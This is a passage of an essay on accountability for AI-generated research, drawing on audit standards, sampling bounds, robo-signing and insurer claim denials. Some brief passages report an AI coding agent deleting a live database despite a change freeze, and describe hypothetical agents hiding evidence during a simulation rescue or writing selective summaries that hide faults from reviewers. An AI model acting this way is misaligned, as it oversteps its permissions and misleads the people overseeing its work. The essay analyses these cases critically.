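On the stated-checks view, a signer who cannot read everything should say exactly what they checked, how they checked it and what they did not check. Readers can then decide how far to trust each part, just as they can discount a reported correlation if they know it was one of 200 tested. Signers can meet this requirement, and their statement tells readers about this particular paper rather than about the system that wrote it.

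Some researchers already state what they checked. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the checks people made on an AI-generated manuscript before submitting it to a conference. They confirmed that the code tested the stated hypotheses, that the tables and figures matched the code's output, and that every reference existed and supported the sentence citing it. They also corrected a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another, when the two performed about equally well.

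A specific statement can also turn out to be false, which makes it more informative than a general one. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), a paper on invented scenes in AI-written autobiographies, lists the checks made on its AI-drafted text. An earlier version of this disclosure said that humans had produced all the labels in the paper's dataset, but a language model had produced them, and the author had ruled on only a few critical items. External review caught the error, and the author corrected it. The paper also says that its author takes full responsibility for the contents, but no reviewer could have caught a similar error in that sentence, because it doesn't say who did what.

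The same disclosure reports that every headline number was "independently re-derived", which could mean by a person or by a program. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, recommends that publications state who verified the indispensable steps of an argument and what any numerical evidence establishes.

### What an auditor's report promises

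Financial auditors routinely sign for more than they have read. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 3101* requires the auditor's report to say that the standards require "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, and that the auditor examined evidence "on a test basis".

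PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor must gather enough evidence to make the risk of approving seriously wrong accounts appropriately low, whether the cause is error or fraud. An auditor who can't get that evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An auditor who claims reasonable assurance must therefore have reduced the risk to that level, and can't use the term to excuse having done little work.

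"On a test basis" means that the auditor examined some of the evidence and not necessarily all of it. The report would look the same whether the auditor had opened 50 invoices or 500. Investors can accept this because other rules govern how auditors choose what to examine. PCAOB's *AS 2315* requires auditors to examine every item that is too important to leave to chance, and to give all the others an opportunity to be selected for the sample. They must also project any errors they find onto the items they didn't examine. If a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains a total of $3,000 in overstatements, the auditor can project $60,000 for the whole set and compare that with the amount they can tolerate.

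Research has no such rules, so a scientist who wrote only that they had checked an AI's output "on a test basis" would tell readers very little. They would have to report the numbers from their checks. The scientist would also lack an auditor's independence. A company's managers are responsible for its accounts and an outsider gives an opinion on them, but a scientist who signs a Kosmos paper has both roles. A second signer could help, as in the quality assurance statements on drug safety studies.

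Auditors must also describe any matter that called for especially difficult or subjective judgment, and explain how they dealt with it. This requirement would work well in research too. A scientist signing the Kosmos report on type 2 diabetes could point out that the ranking depends on a score the system invented, and say whether other reasonable scores gave the same ranking.

Accountants also write agreed-upon procedures reports, which are closer to a scope statement. In these, the accountant reports which procedures they carried out and what they found. Under XRB's New Zealand standard, *ISRS (NZ) 4400*, the accountant gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions.

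### What a clean spot check supports

In a scope statement, the signer often reports inspecting a random sample and finding nothing wrong. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 manuscripts at random from the 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and all 30 pass. (*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives the total as 719, which makes almost no difference here.)

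Let p be the share of manuscripts with a fault, and d the probability that the check catches a fault when there is one. Each manuscript in the sample then shows a fault with probability p × d, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − pd)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the fault rate:

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

If the check finds every fault (d = 1), 30 clean manuscripts give an upper bound of 9.5 percent, or about 69 of the 722. If it finds only half (d = 0.5), the bound doubles to 19 percent, or about 137. These are upper bounds, not estimates, and there might be no faulty manuscripts. But if more than 69 were faulty and the check were perfect, a sample of 30 would have no faults less than about 5 percent of the time.

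Surgeons use a simpler version. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have seen no cases of a complication to divide three by their number of patients for an upper limit on its rate. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations can therefore rule out only complication rates above about 5 percent.

The bound assumes that the reviewer chose manuscripts at random from the whole pile, decided beforehand what counts as a fault, and had the same chance of catching each fault, independently of the others. It also assumes a very large pile, so it is slightly too high for 722 manuscripts.

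The hardest assumption to justify is the value of d. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine a misstatement without recognizing it, so even examining every item would not help. A signer could estimate d by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Without such an estimate, reporting the bound for two or three values of d would be safer than assuming the check is perfect.

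### The audit of Kosmos

Kosmos has had a larger check than most research systems, but the check had flaws. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. In the instructions for one report, they described the statements as a random sample. Expert scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted. They could read the report for context but were not allowed to follow its links to the code and papers.

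| Type of statement | How the experts judged it | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it with their own analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Took the reported results as correct and asked whether the statement reasonably followed | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

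Mitchener and colleagues published the percentages, and the counts follow from them.

In one refuted statement, Kosmos reported a very strong and significant correlation between carnosine and a group of membrane fats in mice. The expert found a weak, non-significant one and thought the system had mixed up the values for some of the animals. Someone who read only the report would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

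The audit was lenient in some ways. The experts' numbers did not have to match exactly if the central idea held, and nobody evaluated the figures. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the developers clarified it or supplied more information, then asked the expert to decide. Some statements may therefore have passed in a clearer form than the one in the report.

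On this evidence, a signer could truthfully certify that experts supported 81 of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They could add that, at the same rate, a new report with 75 to 100 claims would contain about 15 to 21 false ones. They could not identify the false claims or be sure that the rate applies to a different kind of data.

They should also give the accuracy for each type of statement. A paper's main conclusion is usually an interpretation, and only 57.9 percent of the interpretations were right. That rate is imprecise because it comes from only nineteen statements, but a reader who saw only the overall accuracy of 79.4 percent would probably trust the conclusion too much.

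### Saying what a check tested

Eigner and colleagues point out that a passing check certifies only what the software received, which may differ from what the author wrote. They illustrate this with the claim that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. An AI that picked whichever reading was easier to confirm could honestly report a pass.

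Their system tested both readings. Two of its three tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The third, MATLAB, found the right value but could not prove that it was the maximum, so the system recorded its result as inconclusive. Eigner and colleagues want the wording to match the evidence: "proved" for a general proof or exact certificate, "checked on examples" for particular cases, and "numerically supported" for approximate calculations. They set a good example in their own paper by stating that they did not run the later stages of their procedure, including the audit of whether each check matched its claim.

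A scope statement for a Kosmos-style report could follow the same principle and still be short. In this invented example, R.S. is the signing author and the report has four narratives with 100 claims:

| Part of the work | Statement |
|---|---|
| Checked in full | R.S. read all 100 claims. For the five in the abstract, R.S. also read the code, reran it from the raw data and read the cited papers. One needed correcting. |
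| Sampled | A script picked 20 of the other 95 claims at random. R.S. traced each to its code or paper, found four wrong and corrected them. At that rate, about 15 of the remaining 75 are wrong. These 75 are in an appendix marked "unverified". |
| Checked by software or AI | Software confirmed that every cited paper exists. A model from another developer compared the numbers in the text with the code's output. It had caught 14 of 20 errors that R.S. planted as a test. |
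| Not inspected | Nobody opened the roughly 165 agent trajectories that the report does not cite. Nobody checked how the laboratory prepared the dataset. |

If each claim in the abstract takes four hours and each sampled claim takes one, these checks take 40 hours, plus the time to read the report. Reading all the code and papers from an average Kosmos run, rather than only those behind these 25 claims, would take an estimated 960 hours. To write the statement, R.S. also had to make a decision that a general declaration would not have required. Few scientists would want to publish 75 claims under their name after writing that about 15 are probably wrong, so R.S. moved all 75 to an appendix, where readers can treat them as leads.

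### Blanket disclaimers

Lawyers and busy authors could easily turn scope statements into boilerplate. If every paper said only that its authors had checked selected results and that errors might remain, readers could not tell which results had been checked, and authors could use the statement to excuse any error.

Auditors have rules against this. When they describe a difficult matter, they may not use language that could seem to minimize their responsibility for it. If they could not examine something important, PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires them to give the reasons and to use "except for" or a similar phrase rather than "subject to", which is not clear or forceful enough. The exception must also concern the possible effect on the accounts, not just the missing check. In the sabotage monitor example, the lead researcher would have to write both that nobody had inspected the scoring script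 and that the 77.5 percent catch rate could be wrong if the script mishandled some of the runs.

A research signer also cannot leave readers to judge whether the checks were sufficient, because readers have not agreed to the checks in advance. Clients in an agreed-upon procedures engagement have done so, and under PCAOB's *AT Section 201* they take on that responsibility. An editor could agree to a list of checks on readers' behalf and reject papers whose authors had not done them.

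### Checking as little as possible

More seriously, the view seems to reward the signer who checks least. A signer who writes "I inspected nothing" makes a true statement in a few seconds, while one who spends 40 hours on checks makes a dozen statements, any of which might turn out to be false.

Readers would probably trust the first paper less, but many will never read the statement. The better reply is to set a minimum for the checks. Auditors cannot rely on sampling for the most important items, and they should ordinarily decline to give an opinion when a client significantly restricts what they may examine. A scientist who chooses not to look has imposed the restriction themselves, which does not make signing any more justified.

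For research, the minimum should cover every claim in the title and abstract, and any other result that readers are likely to act on. A named person would trace each one to the raw data, read the code that produced it and the sources it depends on, and confirm that the analysis tested the claim as worded. These checks would have caught the error in the sabotage monitor report, because the catch rate was its central claim.

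The minimum requires some of the reading that AI was supposed to spare people, and for a 200-page proof it might require nearly all of it. I think that much reading is reasonable for a paper's main claim. Authors who find it too much can still release the work unsigned.

### One error in many places

Sampling works best when errors are scattered. Three of OpenAI's manuscripts shared a single error, and a random sample of 30 from 722 would miss all three about 88 percent of the time. Sampling would also do little to catch errors that the check cannot detect. If a laboratory mislabeled the samples in its dataset, every claim could match its code perfectly and still be wrong. For such errors, d in the formula would be close to zero. With 30 clean items, the bound exceeds 100 percent once d falls below 9.5 percent, so the sample rules out nothing.

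Repeating an analysis isn't necessarily a good check on a finding. When Mitchener and colleagues repeated the analysis behind the Alzheimer's finding, all five runs supported the claim, but all five would have inherited any fault in the data. The check against a separate dataset was therefore better evidence.

The PCAOB's sampling rules suggest partial remedies. Auditors must consider what caused each error they find, and a signer who does the same can search for that cause throughout the work. Auditors must also sample from a source that could reveal the kind of error they are looking for, since nobody can find a missing invoice by sampling the recorded ones. A reviewer who sampled from the 80 scored runs of the sabotage monitor would have missed the 20 timeouts. Auditors examine the most important items in full, and a signer could do the same for anything that many claims depend on, such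 as a shared lemma or the script that cleans the data.

This works only for shared parts that somebody has identified. Eigner and colleagues have each of their tools formulate a claim from scratch, so that a mistake in one tool's code does not spread to the others. But the same AI writes all the formulations and could misread the claim every time. Eigner and colleagues recommend repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer, and concede that if every formulation gets a claim wrong in the same way, only a person who knows what the author meant will notice. R.S. could properly carry out every check in the scope statement and still publish a false result because of a mislabeled dataset. Readers could see from the statement that nobody had checked the dataset, but the paper would still need correcting.

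## The view that signing names who answers for errors

On the answerability view, a signature identifies in advance the person who will have to explain any error in the paper, correct it and bear the consequences. It does not certify that anyone has checked the work. If R.S.'s paper turns out to rest on a mislabeled dataset, readers will already know from the signature who has to fix it.

A signer on these terms can't reply that the dataset was not on the list of things checked, because the duty covers the whole paper. The signer can also decide how much to check without being told. Suppose a claim has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, an hour's check would reveal the error, and a public correction would be as bad for the signer as losing 20 hours of work. If every error came to light, a signer who skipped the check would lose the equivalent of four hours on average, so a sensible signer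 would do it. If only one error in 50 came to light, the average loss would be about five minutes, much less than the hour the check takes. Errors mostly come to light when other people use a claim, so the signer has most reason to check the claims that matter to others, and this matches effort to stakes more closely than a fixed list of checks could.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems build and test, also argues that people who expect to have to justify a decision make it differently. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason for naming the person beforehand, arguing that what someone answers for after a harm depends on the duties they had before it.

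The incentive to check is only as strong as the signer's share of the loss. A false claim about a drug could waste millions on a clinical trial, and the doctoral student who signed for the claim could never repay that money. Hardwig's doubts about sanctions also apply here. Whether liability makes signers check more is an empirical question.

### Why an AI system cannot sign

Publishers already reason this way about AI. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted COPE's statement, according to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On these grounds, even a model that never made a mistake would be ineligible for authorship.

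*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that nobody can fire an AI system, take away its license or imprison it, and that it cannot compensate the people it harms. A company can retrain or withdraw a system, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains why that differs from holding a person accountable, using the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could restart the job by making changes that hide evidence the scientists need. A human might hold back, knowing that their own future was at stake. When an AI system makes such changes, the consequences fall on the people and software around it, not on the process that chose the action.

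Levy (2025), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI cannot answer for a paper, but argues that many human co-authors can't either. In large medical collaborations, perhaps nobody understands both the overall argument and each component well enough to vouch for them. Levy also considers a weaker reading of ICMJE's accountability criterion, under which an author need only be able to set up procedures for checking any part of the work. He thinks this standard is too weak, because a research coordinator who did none of the research could meet it.

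That is a good objection to awarding credit on this basis. It is a weaker objection to a signature that only identifies who will answer for errors, since a coordinator with authority over the data and the budget might do that job well. The answerability view therefore works best if journals separate answering for errors from credit, as Rennie and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s.

ICMJE's next inference is weaker. It says that chatbots cannot be responsible and concludes, "Therefore, humans are responsible". This follows only if somebody must be responsible. A journal can refuse to publish a paper unless somebody has a duty to correct it, but it cannot ensure that somebody deserves the blame for any errors.

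### Repair, explanation and blame

"Taking responsibility" can mean accepting a duty to repair the damage, explain what happened, or take the blame. Suppose a scientist publishes the Kosmos report on mice without reading it, and a reader writes to say that the correlation between carnosine and membrane fats is wrong.

The scientist can fully repair the error by paying a statistician to redo the analysis, publishing a correction, and writing to everyone who cited the result. This takes data, money and authority over the paper. Having read the report beforehand would speed up the repair, but it isn't necessary.

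They could work out from the code how the error arose, for example whether the system had mixed up some of the animals, but they cannot give their own reasons for believing the correlation, because they had none beyond trust in the system. On Mirończuk's (2026) account in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, this makes their responsibility merely nominal. Mirończuk requires authors to be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution without treating a model's output as sufficient justification, and final approval of the text is not enough. They need not be able to produce the result from scratch, but this standard still brings back much of the reading that the answerability view was supposed to make optional.

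Finding the cause of an error also requires records. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped design its experiments, write its programs and interpret its results, and drafted substantial portions of the text. The named authors are responsible for the claims and citations, but they did not consistently record which model versions they used. If one version caused an error, they could correct it but might be unable to explain it.

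A person can accept blame without deserving it. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's well-hidden fraud accepts the consequences but may have done nothing wrong. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) separates legal liability, which varies by jurisdiction, from moral responsibility, which may depend on what a person knew and controlled. The scientist with the mouse paper probably deserves blame for publishing it unread, but not for mixing up the animals.

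### The responsibility gap

The main objection to the view is based on the conditions of knowledge and control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither predict nor control. With ordinary products, we can use these conditions to decide who is responsible. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because they knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

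Machines that learn fit neither case. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's staff did not command the elevator to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

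In a footnote, he rejects the idea of having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He writes that if every such machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. The same problem applies to Kosmos, because checking a whole run would take about as long as doing the work by hand.

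A research paper is easier to control than Matthias's adaptive elevator. The elevator acts before anybody can step in, while a paper has no effect until somebody releases it. The knowledge condition is also easier to meet than it looks. We blame a driver who knows the brakes are worn, even though the driver doesn't know at which corner they will fail. A scientist who knows that about a fifth of a system's statements are wrong, but not which ones, is in a similar position. Statistics about a machine's performance can show that somebody took an unreasonable risk, though Matthias says they don't answer the question of responsibility because they are no guarantee against a particular error. He allows for blame based on risk when he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings.

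Some of the gap remains, because a signer might test the system, make sensible checks, and still publish a false claim due to a failure nobody had seen before. It would be unfair to blame the signer for that. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. A journal could likewise require the signer to correct the paper without treating the error as misconduct.

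### The nearest human

People often assign blame before asking who had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how the press and official reports explained accidents in automated systems. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

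One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand. One raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The official report named several causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

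Elish also cites a US aviation rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft. The rule establishes in advance who answers, as the answerability view recommends. In her view, automation has since spread control among designers, manufacturers and software, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

Something similar could happen with the sabotage monitor. The engineer who approved the faulty scoring script is easy to blame because the merge record names them, but the laboratory decided how many changes the engineer would approve in a day, and perhaps nobody had written down how to count a timeout. If the inquiry stops at the engineer, the people who could prevent the next error have little reason to change anything, which defeats the purpose of the signature.

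Elish relies on a few famous accidents, and she describes public perceptions, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and the press blamed the computer. Errors in research often surface slowly too, which leaves time to find out who had control.

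### Who chose to publish

A defender of the view can reply that the signer differs from the pilot because nobody has to publish an AI's output. Whoever chose to use the system and release the results took the risk and should answer for it. The strength of this reply depends on who signed.

A supervisor might hand a junior researcher 40 AI-written code changes at noon and want them approved by evening. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that control requires the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant information, tools to change things, and time to intervene. The researcher has the access and the tools but not the time, and might lose the job by refusing. If an error gets through, most of the blame belongs to the supervisor, unless the researcher saw it and approved it anyway, because the researcher chose only to approve the changes and not the system, the volume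 or the deadline. For such cases, the paper recommends moving the responsibility to the role that already holds the controls.

In a university laboratory, the person who answers for errors is usually the principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs it. The investigator chose the AI system, decided how many papers to publish, and will receive much of the credit. They could have published fewer papers or hired somebody to check them. The case for holding them responsible is therefore strong, even for errors they could not have found themselves. It is weaker if the developer changed the model without telling anyone, or if a member of the team hid a failed check. Rivals who publish ten times as much create pressure, but the investigator still decides how much to publish.

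A company usually has the most control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts how an AI coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data, improving recovery, and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan. No user could have made all these changes. A company can also pay for damage that would ruin a scientist. But it can only explain itself through its staff, and if it pays a fine, the people who made the decision may lose nothing.

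### Institutions, operators and separate parts

If no individual can fairly answer for a whole paper, a journal could accept a signature from an institution. A university outlasts its researchers, so it could keep the data and correct the paper after R.S. had left. But it might investigate its own errors slowly to protect its reputation.

Responsibility for errors could also fall on whoever built or runs the AI system. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects the person, group or company that created a system to hold both responsibility and credit for its results, at least initially. That is reasonable when the creator also runs the system and publishes the output. OpenAI did both, and promised to take responsibility for the correctness of its AI-written mathematics. That expectation is less reasonable for Edison Scientific, which cannot know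 whether a customer mislabeled a dataset.

Several people could also sign for separate parts. Levy considers this the least disruptive way to keep accountability as a condition of authorship. The physicists in Di Bella and colleagues' report describe a similar arrangement, in which the team shares accountability for its results and each member is responsible for their own contribution. This approach is weakest where the parts meet. In the sabotage monitor example, one person could sign for the test tasks and another for the code, while nobody signs for the decision about what counts as a miss.

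*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that every autonomous system come with a "responsibility map" that assigns duties according to who controls an action, who could foresee the risk, who could prevent the harm, and who has a formal role. Drawing the map before the work starts should show where one party's duties meet another's. The same paper warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an "illusion of accountability". *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise accepts a final human sign-off as a safeguard only if the signer can exercise control.

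The duties can be divided among signers. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) lists six things that a genuine responsibility relationship needs: a bearer, a claim or decision, an expected action, a standard, an audience, and a consequence for failure. "The authors take full responsibility" specifies little beyond the bearer. A fuller statement would let readers hold each party to a specific duty. It might say that R.S. will answer questions about the analysis within 30 days, that a named colleague will do the same for the dataset, and that the university will keep the files for ten years and pay for any correction.

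### Identifiers for AI authors

All these arrangements depend on readers being able to find the people behind an AI's work. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, report that an AI identity called Project Rachel published more than a dozen papers, was cited, and was invited to review for a journal. In a white paper dated July 1, 2026, they propose a public identifier for AI scientists, modeled on ORCID, which gives human researchers a permanent number.

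Their proposal has five requirements:

1. a link from every AI author to the ORCID of at least one human operator, who must log in to authorize it;
2. one persistent identifier for each AI author;
3. a record of the model, its version, the operator and the creation date;
4. a format that publishers and databases can read automatically;
5. a registry that anyone can search.

If a paper contained fabricated data, a journal could follow the link to the operator. The login should also make it harder to name somebody without their consent. Vidal and Monperrus cite a case in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without that person's knowledge. A prototype is already online, and they want a nonprofit to run the registry.

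Vidal and Monperrus do not try to settle whether AI systems should be authors, and journals that follow ICMJE would still refuse them as authors. The identifier also depends more on honesty than the proposal suggests. Journals could use it to reject AI-written manuscripts automatically, so operators have a good reason not to register. The link to a human is only as reliable as the human's own identifier, and the white paper reports that AI identities have obtained identifiers in existing systems.

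Operators may also keep the same identifier when they switch to a new model. Unless the registry keeps old versions of each record, a reader might not learn which model wrote a paper. Because the link must lead to a person's ORCID, the identifier could point to an employee when the company made the decisions, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

The proposal also doesn't limit how much one person can answer for. FARS wrote 100 papers in less than ten days, and its operator could register it once and become the responsible party for all of them. If 20 of them needed correcting and each correction took a week, the operator would need 20 weeks.

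## What approvers do when there is too much to inspect

An operator who must correct every bad paper from a system that writes ten a day has a strong reason to check them but very little time to do so. All four views of signing depend on what operators do in this position, so each has a problem if operators sign without checking.

### How checking gives way

An engineer with two hours a day to review code can spend 12 minutes on each of ten changes. If AI agents raise the number to 40, each gets three minutes, and the engineer must either hold up most of the changes or approve some they have barely read. Because colleagues are waiting and most of the changes are probably fine, the engineer starts approving by default.

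Three minutes is long enough to read a summary, which the agent usually wrote. In the sabotage monitor example, the agent might write that it simplified the scoring script and that all tests pass. Both statements would be true, but neither mentions timeouts. The engineer depends on the agent under review to point out its own mistakes.

Adding approvers may not help, because each can assume that another has looked. Suppose a reviewer who reads every change carefully catches 60 percent of faults and misses 40 percent. Three such reviewers would together miss only 6.4 percent if their misses were independent. But if each relies on the others and reads only one change in five, each catches 12 percent, and together they miss 68 percent, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

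Refusing a change also takes more work than approving it. The engineer has to explain the objection, wait for a new version and read that too. Approval takes one click, and a fault may surface months later or never. Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026) argue in *Principles of Responsible Work* that employers end up rewarding irresponsible use of AI, because responsible use takes time and AI only looks productive if it saves time.

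Eventually, readers learn to discount the signature. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and a careful approver stops 80 percent of the faulty ones. About 2 percent of the changes that person approves will be faulty. If only a quarter of all approvals are careful and the rest stop nothing, about 8 percent of all approved changes will be faulty. Readers can't tell from the merge record which approvals were careful, so a sensible reader assumes 8 percent for all of them, which gives approvers one less reason to be careful.

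### Ten thousand documents a month

American mortgage companies had faced much of this problem by 2010. In many states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a borrower's home. To win without a trial, it files an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts such as how much the borrower owes.

Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, estimated in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. Moon (2010), in *Robo signing comes under scrutiny*, reported the figure as 10,000 cases, but the 10,000 included papers other than affidavits, such as deeds and assignments (which transfer a mortgage from one lender to another), so one case could account for several documents.

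Outside lawyers drafted the documents. Stephan's staff prepared them for signature and brought them to him in bulk. He assumed that his staff had checked them, but they had not, because they relied on the lawyers to get the information right. After he signed, a notary in the same department completed the document without Stephan present.

Stephan gave more detail in a deposition for a Maine case (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). By then he was receiving 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. He testified that he compared the figures in each affidavit with GMAC's computer system "in general terms" and looked at the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached, although the affidavit in that case stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached. He agreed that he did not know whether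 the rest of what he signed was true.

He also estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At that rate, 400 documents would take 33 to 67 hours. Not all the documents were affidavits, so the estimate could be right for some. But even at five minutes each, he could have signed at most 96 affidavits in an eight-hour day.

Stephan signed GMAC's affidavits without examining them, even though he knew that judges relied on them. His pay did not depend on how many he signed, and he believed he was following the company's procedures.

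Employees of other large companies gave similar testimony that summer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, stopped foreclosures and evictions in 23 states. Moon reported that the company called the problem a technical defect and denied any fraud. ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal* counted one joint investigation by all 50 state attorneys general and at least five federal investigations.

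FlaglerLive reported that the companies' main defense was that their records were largely accurate and the affidavits contained errors of form, not substance. That may be true in most cases, since most borrowers probably did owe the money. But a court asks for a sworn statement from somebody with knowledge so that it doesn't have to take the company's records on trust, and Stephan's signature gave the court very little beyond those records.

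GMAC had a better argument about assignments. It told ProPublica that the signer needed only the proper authority, not knowledge of particular facts. On this account, the signer authorizes a transfer and makes no claim about what they checked. But GMAC had to acknowledge that Stephan had lacked authority to sign one assignment on behalf of another company.

Evidence that personal liability made signers more careful is hard to find. Swearing to a false affidavit can be a crime, but FlaglerLive reported in July 2011 that nobody had faced criminal charges in the robo-signing cases. Stephan reportedly still worked at GMAC, in a different unit. Reuters identified at least six people who had signed thousands of mortgage assignments in the months before its report, even though testimony or court rulings had already identified them as signing foreclosure documents without reading them. Prosecutors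 later convicted Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, but that case concerned forged signatures.

These signers faced a serious penalty in theory but were very unlikely to receive it, so their behavior doesn't show what a likely penalty would have done. GMAC suspended foreclosures only after homeowners' lawyers had questioned its signer under oath, which suggests that having to explain a signature matters more than a penalty nobody expects.

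### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, a doctor at a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna handled these reviews for certain cheap tests and treatments. Software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could refuse it without opening the patient's file.

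According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 74 doctors full time for those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

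The system, called PxDx, changed which claims Cigna refused. Refusing a claim used to cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. The cost of a review therefore protected patients even when no doctor carried one out. That protection was lost once a doctor could sign refusals in batches, which made them cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

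Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. In a fuller rebuttal, Cigna said that it automatically paid 94 percent of the claims that went through PxDx, that the system covered only about 50 low-cost procedures, and that it used simple code matching and no AI. Patients had already received the care, and doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that medical directors reviewed claims whose codes didn't match, but did not say how long they spent on them.

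These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 refusals were 6 percent of the claims, the system handled about 5 million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them. Few people would object to paying those automatically, just as laboratories automatically release normal blood test results. Laboratories hold unusual results for a person to examine. Cigna's system also sent its unusual claims to a doctor, but 1.2 seconds per claim left no time to examine them.

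Cigna could have argued that its published coverage rules left doctors nothing to decide in these cases. The refusal letters would then have been more honest without a doctor's signature. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a letter refusing to cover a $350 vitamin D test, and the signature suggested that a doctor had considered whether he needed the test.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they accuse it of using its doctors to refuse thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge rejected some of their legal claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The rest of the case continued. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages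 of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which also covers a related case in Connecticut. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that on October 30 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people.

The defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed. So the case, like the foreclosures, provides little evidence of what signers do when they expect to be held responsible for their own mistakes.

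### Reviewing twice as much code

Software engineers reviewing AI-written code have more expertise in what they approve than the mortgage and insurance signers, who were approving routine paperwork, and more reason to care whether it works. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged code changes per engineer within a year.

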